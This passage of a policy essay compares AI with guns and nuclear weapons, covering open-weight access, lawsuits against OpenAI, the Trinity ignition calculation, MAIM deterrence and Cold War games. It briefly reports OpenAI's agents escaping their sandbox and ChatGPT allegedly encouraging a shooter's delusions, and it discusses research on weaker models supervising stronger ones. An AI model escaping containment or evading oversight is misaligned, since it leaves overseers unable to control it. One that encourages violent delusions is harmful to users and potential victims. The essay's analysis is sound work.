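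*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes a more cautious version of the argument, without mentioning guns. It argues that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways, and calls the balance between defending society and letting it defend itself "delicate". By 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also supported the argument. In a July article for the Wall Street Journal, summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He developed the idea in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Similarly, he argued that no system would be safe if only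 one person had a superintelligent hacker, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Wroe's (2026) *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, which also appeared as Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, replies to Zuckerberg's July article. Wroe cites the American saying that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun, and calls it an ideological principle that gun death statistics contradict. He asks the reader to imagine giving "very big guns" to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. Strategists spent whole careers trying to keep the nuclear balance stable with two main players, and he sees no reason to expect billions to reach a balance by themselves, or to do so without a destructive period first.

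The record of armed civilians gives Dean limited support. Researchers at Texas State University counted 433 active shooter attacks in the United States from 2000 to 2021. Police shot the attacker in 98 of them and bystanders did so in 22, although almost half of those bystanders were security guards or off-duty officers. Unarmed bystanders overpowered the attacker more often, in 42 cases. The count leaves out any would-be attackers who stayed at home for fear of armed civilians. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard reported that violent crime fell in states that made it easier to carry a concealed gun. A panel of the US National Research Council later found the evidence inconclusive, and in 2019 John Donohue and colleagues estimated that such laws had raised violent crime by 13 to 15% after ten years.

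But the record of guns cannot settle the question for AI, because the argument depends on whether a defender with the same tool as the attacker can stop the attack in time. Dean uses this test to justify keeping nuclear weapons in few hands, and applied consistently, it would put some uses of AI on the nuclear side of his comparison. His argument works well for lawsuits, because court rules guarantee the other side a turn to speak. Hacking is a mixed case. The same model can find a weakness for an attacker or a defender, and Zuckerberg points out that companies handling security incidents, including Hugging Face, have relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. However, the defender has to close every important gap and persuade people to install the repair, while the attacker needs only one open gap. The argument is weakest for an engineered pathogen, because having a copy of the model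 that helped design it would not make anyone immune.

Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical risks separately. He proposes limiting the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and developing cures faster, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Wroe thinks it telling that the most dangerous use needs an exception. Zuckerberg also says that the police and the military must always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check, including more computing power and sometimes better models. This condition is sensible, but it depends on the state having the advantage, which is quite far from the equality Dean had in mind.

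Wroe's argument also has a weakness. He says nobody is proposing unlimited access for governments and none for individuals, and that the real alternative is regulation by elected governments. But a government could begin with reasonable safeguards and later use them to keep the best models for itself. Meta and the gun lobby are not alone in this fear, as Altman raised a similar one at the Security Council. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and he rejects the choice between wide and narrow ownership of superintelligence. He told Fortune (2026) that governments should pause advanced AI development and promote controllable tools.

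### Can outlaws keep AI anyway?

Gun owners often say that when guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports the same slogan applied to AI. The slogan's supporters argue that criminals will get open-weight models whatever the law says, so a ban would only take the models away from people who might use them for defence.

This argument is strong for models that are already public, since nobody can recall the copies. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosts more than 200,000 models that generate text, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The argument is weaker for models that do not exist yet. A criminal can make a crude gun in a workshop but cannot train a frontier model there, so the models criminals have next year depend on what a small number of developers decide to publish. Some of those developers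 are in China, which limits what an American ban could achieve. That might change, since *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

### A hypothetical with a hundred attackers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion people use a powerful AI system and that one in ten million of them, or 100 people, wants to kill as many people as possible. Suppose also that each of the 100 succeeds once, and that the system does nothing unless a user asks.

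| Deaths per attack | Attackers | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 |

The 2017 Las Vegas shooting, the deadliest by a single gunman in American history, killed 60 people. A hundred such attacks would kill 6,000, about 2% of the number of people who die from firearms worldwide in a typical year.

Both rows have the same number of users and the same share of malicious ones. If the police or the developer stopped 99 of the 100 attackers, 60 people would die in the first row, and most people would call the policy a success. In the second row, a million would die. Punishing bad users and leaving the tool alone can therefore be reasonable when each user can do only limited damage, and reckless when a single user can kill a million people. Whether the gun comparison holds depends on how many people one user could kill in the worst case. People who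 defend wide access to AI are in effect predicting that this number will stay small, or that defenders with AI will keep it small.

Nobody knows how much harm a rogue actor could do with future AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The blog Astral Codex Ten is less worried about a sudden leap. Most bioterrorists have been very incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. The blog argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a small attack would frighten governments into acting before a large one became possible.

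Attacks are rare and AI improves fast, so the blog admits that there might be no small attack before much more capable models arrive. A ban after the first attack also would not remove models that people had already downloaded, so it would come too late if any of them were capable of much larger attacks.

### Should the maker answer for misuse?

American gun makers have unusual protection from lawsuits. In the late 1990s New Orleans, Chicago and many other cities began to sue them over the costs of gun violence. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Supporters argue that a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger has no defect, that the maker cannot control what a buyer does, and that a company should pay only for harm it causes or could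 have prevented. Opponents dispute the claim about control, arguing that makers can find out which dealers supply criminals and can decide how to advertise. They add that a company with no fear of lawsuits has little reason to do either carefully.

The protection has exceptions. Victims can sue a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting, and Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico relied on the same exception when it accused American gun makers of aiding sales to traffickers, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its suit in 2025.

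Courts are now considering similar questions about chatbots. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). They allege that ChatGPT told the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest, and that it encouraged his delusions. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

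In October the company asked the court to dismiss three of the Florida suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument closely resembles the gun makers' defence, but the second has no equivalent because a rifle is clearly a product. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's design kept Ikner talking and built on what he said. This complaint has no close parallel in most gun cases, because a gun does not converse with its owner.

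The other large group of suits concerns Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The attacker later opened a second account. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for reporting them. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

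In November OpenAI asked Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations and that the company, unlike a licensed psychotherapist, had no duty to protect third parties. They added that, starting in November 2025, use of the account had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. On 3 December Corley ordered that most of the conversations become public, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She had not yet decided whether OpenAI could be liable.

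The Tumbler Ridge suits more closely resemble a suit against a gun dealer who noticed a customer's alarming behaviour than one against a gun maker, because OpenAI could read what its customer wrote. The 2005 Act allows some claims against such a dealer, so claims like these might still be allowed even if Congress passed a similar law for AI companies. But a dealer serves one customer at a time, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, including novelists and frightened people who write about violence. A duty that made companies report users too readily would send the police to the homes of many innocent people.

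The developer of an open-weight model resembles a gun maker much more closely than OpenAI does. Once it has published the weights, it cannot see what users ask, close their accounts or warn the police about them. Anyone who wanted to hold it liable would usually have to show that it was careless to publish the model or tested it too little beforehand.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is the usual counterexample to an assumption that both sides of these arguments tend to make, that a weapon stays common once it has become common. The example comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades rival warlords were using them by the thousand, most famously at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Perrin believed that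 Japan then had more guns than any European country. After the Tokugawa family took control of the country in the early 1600s, its government put gunsmiths under supervision and limited their orders. Samurai went back to the sword, which they considered more honourable. When the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853, Japanese guns had hardly changed in two centuries.

Perrin wrote with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can give up a technology. His story appeals for the same reason to people who want to restrain AI. Historians have since raised serious objections to it. Tsukamoto Manabu found that in some domains villagers owned more guns than the samurai. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes how farmers used guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, and how officials came to treat them largely as farm tools.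 The authorities registered and restricted guns but never got rid of them, and samurai continued to study gunnery.

The other objection is that peace explains most of the decline, without any need for a love of swords. Japan's wars had ended, and a single government had defeated its rivals. It faced no serious threat from abroad, so it needed fewer guns and had little reason to improve them. Once foreign warships appeared, Japanese leaders hurried to buy and make modern weapons, and both sides in the civil war of 1868 fought with imported rifles.

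Japan did not give up the gun. For about two centuries under Tokugawa rule, villagers kept large numbers of guns and very rarely used them against officials, even during protests. This is some evidence that a society can live with a dangerous tool if its customs and rules discourage violence. It gives little support to the idea that the United States and China could set AI aside, because they are rivals and Tokugawa Japan had no rival to fear.

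### The five questions

The questions from the previous section have different answers for an AI model on a company's servers and for one that people can download.

| Question | Guns | AI on a company's servers | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst single event? | Dozens of deaths | Unknown | Unknown |
| How many people could cause it? | Hundreds of millions | Users who get past the company's checks | Anyone with the model and a suitable computer |
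| Is there a scarce physical input? | No | Yes, chips | Yes for training, much less for use |
| Is harm visible in time to correct it? | Yes | Often, if the company looks at its records | Less often, and nobody can recall the model |
| Can it act without a user's instruction to do harm? | No | Yes | Yes |

The attackers in the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases used guns, so the worst possible event was the same as for guns. Whatever a chatbot contributed, the weapon limited how many people one attacker could kill. Gun law is a useful source of ideas for such cases, including waiting periods, duties on sellers and rules about who may buy. The comparison is misleading for an AI system that could give one person a far more destructive weapon or start an attack nobody had asked for.

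## Nuclear weapons as a comparison for danger, racing and deterrence

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may mean that AI could kill everyone, that rival states will race to build it, or that threats of attack can deter those rivals. Each claim depends on a different part of nuclear history, so a person can accept one and reject the others. The closest precedent for the claim about danger comes from the early months of the Manhattan Project, when physicists wondered whether their bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

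### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group of physicists to Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned. Bethe soon found unrealistic assumptions in Teller's figures, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to consult Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists.

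The best surviving version of the calculation is a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. They imagined a region of air that a bomb had heated, and compared two rates. Nitrogen nuclei that collide and react release energy into the region. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the physicists calculated a safety factor:

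safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

When they were unsure of a figure, they deliberately erred towards overstating the danger. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction practically every time two nuclei touched. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, with a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. By their figures, a bomb would have had to burn over a thousand tonnes of fissile material to heat enough air to that temperature. The first nuclear test, Trinity, burned roughly one kilogram. The report's summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions is "likely to be started".

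The three physicists chose the word "likely" deliberately, and they ended by recommending more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood ruled out the danger for both the air and the oceans. They found that the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

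Many retellings include a probability of about three in a million that the test would ignite the air, which comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, which describes the same interview, Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. The second figure is nine times the first, and it is a limit rather than a calculated result. Neither seems to come from the 1946 calculation, which compares energies and does not produce a probability. Bethe told Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite, and in 1976 he wrote that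 it had never been a matter of probabilities.

Bethe was right about the physics, but people who rely on a calculation also have to allow for mistakes in it. If there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is at least one in 10,000, however safe the calculation makes the test look. American physicists made such a mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because at Trinity they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

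### Does AI have an equivalent calculation?

Nobody can calculate the danger of AI in this way, because researchers do not know which quantities to compare. They do have scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's average error falls as developers add data and computing power. But they cannot tell from a low average error whether the model will deceive anyone.

The nearest equivalent to a spreading fire is AI that improves AI. If each generation of models speeds up research enough to produce a bigger improvement in the next, progress accelerates; otherwise it levels off. One could write this as a ratio like the safety factor, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A high value would show that AI was improving quickly, but not that people would lose control of it.

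Joshua Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues attempted something closer to the 1946 calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which a weaker model tries to supervise a stronger one, and estimated how often supervision would succeed as the gap in skill grew. At one fixed gap, it succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a far more capable system, which he calls the Compton constant. The games are a reasonable start, but nobody knows whether a debating game exaggerates or understates the difficulty of supervising a real system. The physicists of 1946 could be confident that their assumptions exaggerated the danger.

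Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* treats the episode as a model of discipline because the physicists took a frightening idea seriously and investigated it. It argues that people who warn about AI should likewise examine capability, likelihood and consequences separately, and applies this to Dario Amodei's warning of September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

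It is fair to ask for evidence for a claim that specific, but the physicists did not demand extraordinary evidence from Teller before they investigated his idea that a bomb might ignite the air. They assumed the worst about whatever they did not know and required the calculation to show that the air would not burn. Bethe (1946) told the public that its concern about such a chain reaction was "very well taken". By that standard, an AI developer who wants to go ahead should supply most of the evidence.

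### The Manhattan Project as a model and a warning

In 2024 a commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as good as people at every mental task. It recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies under defence rules. The original Manhattan Project was much more of a state enterprise. The government built secret towns, employed about 130,000 people at the peak and tested a bomb less than three years after the army took charge in 1942.

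The Manhattan Project shows that a government can greatly speed up a technology if scientists already understand the principle behind it. Physicists achieved a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and they knew roughly what they still had to make. AI developers, by contrast, disagree about what AGI requires and how they would recognise it.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning about racing, because it continued after its main opponent had dropped out. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter by Leo Szilard telling President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission the year before. But in June 1942 German officials decided against a large programme because they did not expect it to produce a weapon in time for the war. The Allies did not learn how far behind the Germans were until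 late 1944, when an intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around then, but almost everyone else stayed. The Trinity test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret, as Rebecca Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks.

American and Chinese AI companies know more about each other than the Allies knew about Germany's nuclear program, because they release products that anyone can test. Unlike the Allies, neither country is racing an opponent that has given up. The German case is still a reason for a government to keep checking whether its rival is as close as it fears, and to decide in advance what it would do if the rival isn't.

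### Szilard's secrecy and Stalin's spies

Szilard tried to prevent a race by keeping nuclear research secret. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published that spring. American physicists did not organise a system of voluntary censorship until 1940.

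According to Hatz, Katja Grace's 2015 study judged the success of these efforts limited or ambiguous, although they probably contributed to the later censorship and made physicists think harder about where their work might lead. They may also have slowed Germany a little. Fermi withheld measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, while German physicists rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. But in 1942 the silence itself alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. He noticed that American journals no longer published anything about fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

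The Soviet Union learned more about the American bomb from spies than from scientific journals. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, and several others passed on detailed information, including the design of the plutonium bomb. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) notes that Stalin authorised a Soviet project in 1942 but expanded it massively only after Hiroshima. So secrecy didn't prevent the arms race, and using the bomb accelerated it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and its scientists could probably have built one without spies a year or two later.

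Some people propose leaving most AI safety research until just before anyone can build a very powerful system, when researchers will know what they are dealing with. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) uses this history to argue against that plan. The leading project would have to be far enough ahead to pause, but Ord expects leaks to keep its rivals close behind. His argument is stronger for ideas than for equipment, since a spy can memorise an algorithm but cannot carry away a data centre. It also applies mainly to a leader that is unwilling to share its lead. Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project in general terms before they used the bomb, in the hope of an agreement. Nobody tried this, so we cannot know whether it would have worked.

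### Is it an arms race?

In the strict sense, an arms race is a contest in which rivals acquire weapons in response to each other's. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. They accept that there could be one in particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons. A missile is useful to its owner largely because it threatens somebody else, whereas a Chinese hospital can use AI to read scans without threatening anyone, and American patients may benefit if the hospital publishes what it learns.

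Some researchers have looked for better models of AI competition than the nuclear arms race alone. Stafford and colleagues combine features of a nuclear arms race and a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the goal is and the first to reach it gains the most. In their model, the danger is greatest when the competitors are closely matched, and safety research can increase the risk if it makes a developer confident enough to deploy an immature system sooner. Barnhart compares AI with the space race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed partly for prestige.

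People who expect superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, can argue that if the first state to build it could disarm all the others, even civilian AI research would be a step towards a decisive weapon. Its use in hospitals would hardly change that. The dispute over whether AI development is an arms race is therefore largely about whether one state could gain such an advantage. The label "arms race" also affects policy, because officials who believe they are in one tend to assume that the other side is ahead and to build accordingly. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American missile production grew rapidly under his presidency, even though satellite photographs had shown by late 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles.

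### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two states can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, usually because it keeps missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. Each knows this, so neither has a reason to strike first. Suppose that a successful attack is worth G to the attacker, that retaliation would cost it L, and that retaliation follows with probability p. The attack is a bad bet if

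p > G ÷ (G + L)

If G, the gain from an unanswered attack, is 100 and L, the loss from retaliation, is 10,000, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a rational leader. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when the attacker strongly doubts that the victim would fire back. It does not protect against accidents, false alarms or leaders who misjudge the odds.

The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, runs as follows.

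1. The first state to control superintelligence might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals could not trust promises of good behaviour, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could stop it. They might corrupt the training secretly, attack the computers through the internet or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.
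4. A government that expects this has little reason to try for dominance, so it holds back.

They believe the major powers are already close to this situation. To make it safer, they propose that states tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and be open enough about them that rivals do not attack an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while sabotage under MAIM comes before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make this point themselves in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They therefore reject objections by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney that sabotage is hard to trace and that retaliation would be unreliable, since sabotage can ruin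 a training run whether or not anyone knows who did it.

This is a good answer, but it means the long peace between the nuclear powers is not evidence for MAIM. The relevant evidence is the record of attacks on weapons programmes, which is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb.

### Objections to sabotage as deterrence

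The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and separately David Abecassis, have raised an objection that the formula above helps explain. A state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage, so defiance leaves it only slightly worse off. If G is still 100 but L is only 10, the chance of successful sabotage has to exceed 91% for the threat to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. They add that rivals could gradually raise the penalty as the state continued its project. This would increase L, but it would also bring the two sides closer to war.

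*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, discusses the difficulty of detecting a rival's progress in AI. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellite images do not show. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a project that did not exist, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely. Spying to learn how far a rival has got also looks the same as spying to steal its methods, so it could itself cause a crisis.

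Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that frightened states with poor information would consider sabotage anyway, and that MAIM at least encourages them to explain their intentions first. This reply supports their advice more than it justifies the word "assured", because a state that cannot tell when its rival is close to superintelligence cannot be sure of stopping it.

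Thresholds raise a related problem, since a threat works best if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be AI research that runs with no human involvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. They also argue that a threshold can be vague. US generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on American infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested exactly where that line is.

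But companies hand research over to AI systems privately and one task at a time, so the handover is harder to notice than a single event like a blackout. Kluth wrote in September 2026 that the industry had already entered the phase in which AI agents build their successors. If he is right, governments are approaching the threshold without having agreed on what counts as crossing it.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could lead to escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and MAIM would become dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed. But under the same strategy, developers should keep the weights of powerful models away from terrorists. It might be possible to do both, for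 example by guarding the finished weights closely while leaving the buildings exposed, but good computer security tends to keep out foreign agencies as well as terrorists.

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage is self-defence. A government under attack is unlikely to see the sabotage as self-defence, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

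### Prisoner's dilemma or chicken?

Kluth borrows several games from Cold War strategy to describe the AI race, and they lead to different advice. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better. In each pair, the United States' result comes first and China's second.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the US races | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
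| Only China races | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other slows down, racing raises its payoff from 3 to 4, and if the other races, from 1 to 2. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. A country that slows down alone loses the race, so the remedy is an agreement that both can check and enforce.

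Repetition can also help the countries cooperate. Suppose each country slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has cheated. With these numbers, neither country gains by cheating if there is at least a 50% chance of another round after each one. Kluth thinks the Cold War became stable this way. This strategy would not work for AI if the first state to reach superintelligence won permanently, because the loser would have no later round in which to punish the winner.

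Chicken differs only in the bottom row, where both racing is now the worst result. Thomas Schelling, the nuclear strategist, pictured two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Unilateral restraint can be sensible here, because a country that is certain its rival will race does better by slowing down, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. But each side gains by convincing the other that it will never give way, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both drivers do this, they crash. Leaders who believe they are in this game should avoid public vows to win and should keep talking to their rivals.

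The choice between the prisoner's dilemma and chicken depends on whether a race that nobody controls is worse than losing to the other side. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Kluth quotes, fits the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects a hurried developer to lose control of its system will prefer chicken. Even chicken may understate the danger, because it gives a country that races alone the best result, although that country would also face disaster if it lost control of its system.

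Kluth hopes the two countries can move to a stag hunt, a game in which each gains less by racing alone than by sharing the benefits of safe AI. Each would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so reassurance would matter more than punishment.

### Who holds the weapon and who may use it

In War on the Rocks, Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful mainly for showing who has control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, just as the head of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic can make the final decision to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She argues that they face different checks. AI executives answer to investors, whereas voters choose the president, Congress can impeach one, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment to remove one who is unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order.

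The difference between the checks on presidents and on AI executives is real but perhaps smaller than it looks. Impeachment takes weeks, which is too slow to stop a launch that takes minutes, so only an officer's refusal could stop a sudden order. Company boards have some power over executives, but Sam Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of its directors dismissing him in November 2023. Releasing a model also has more in common with selling weapons than with firing them, because the executive is deciding who else may have the model, while a president decides whether to use a weapon.

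Gibbons's other concern is custody. The American military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody can steal one or set it off without permission. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as possible. They have taken some precautions, such as giving a few trusted users early access to Claude Mythos 5 so that those users could fix weaknesses in their software. Unlike warheads, though, AI agents can escape on their own, as OpenAI's did when they got out of their sandbox in July 2026.

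She concludes that if these models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, and she doubts that they can. Her condition is important because a company that describes its model as comparable to a nuclear weapon and then sells access to millions of people is either exaggerating the danger or failing to guard against it.

### Slow harm as the better comparison

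The CISAC essay objects to comparing AI with a nuclear launch and proposes a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the long disruption of climate and food supplies that might follow a nuclear war. Its examples of harm from AI are disinformation, political polarisation, and fake images and recordings that weaken trust in what people see. No single event of this kind is a catastrophe, but such events may combine in ways nobody planned.

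The history of nuclear research gives some support to this view. Physicists examined whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they had built one, and found that it could not. They did not publish calculations of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, when there were already tens of thousands of warheads. The danger they had overlooked involved smoke, food and trade, which weapons designers did not study. AI researchers who concentrate on a sudden takeover could make a similar mistake.

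The comparison is weak in one respect: governments can prevent nuclear winter by preventing the war that would cause it, but there is no obvious moment at which to stop a gradual loss of trust. Deterrence also doesn't work against harm that nobody decides to cause. If slow damage is the main danger, very little of nuclear strategy applies, and the sensible policies are to measure the damage over many years and to make elections, courts and news organisations more robust.

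### The five questions

The answers for nuclear weapons and frontier AI affect the claims about danger, racing and deterrence in different ways.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Claim it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst single event? | Hundreds of thousands of deaths from one weapon, far more from a war | Unknown, with no agreed way to calculate it | Danger |
| How many people could cause it? | The leaders of nine states | A few developers, and anyone who obtains the weights | Deterrence |
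| Is there a scarce physical input? | Yes, fissile material | Yes for training, much less for use | Racing |
| Is harm visible in time to correct it? | No, once a war has begun | Sometimes, but slow harm is hard to trace | Danger |
| Can it act without a user's instruction to do harm? | No | Yes | Deterrence |

Every version of deterrence is limited by the possibility that developers lose control of an AI system. A threat to destroy data centres may persuade a government not to build a dangerous system, because the government has something to lose. Once the developers have lost control, threatening them achieves nothing, and nobody knows what threat, if any, would influence the system.

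## Nuclear weapons as a model for controlling AI

Deterrence lets owners keep a dangerous technology but tries to stop them from using it. After 1945 governments also tried to control nuclear technology itself, and many people want similar controls on AI. Demis Hassabis has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, as a guide. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an AI agency on the same scale, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed one in 2023. The IAEA was a compromise, reached after a much bolder plan failed.

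### The plan to own the world's uranium

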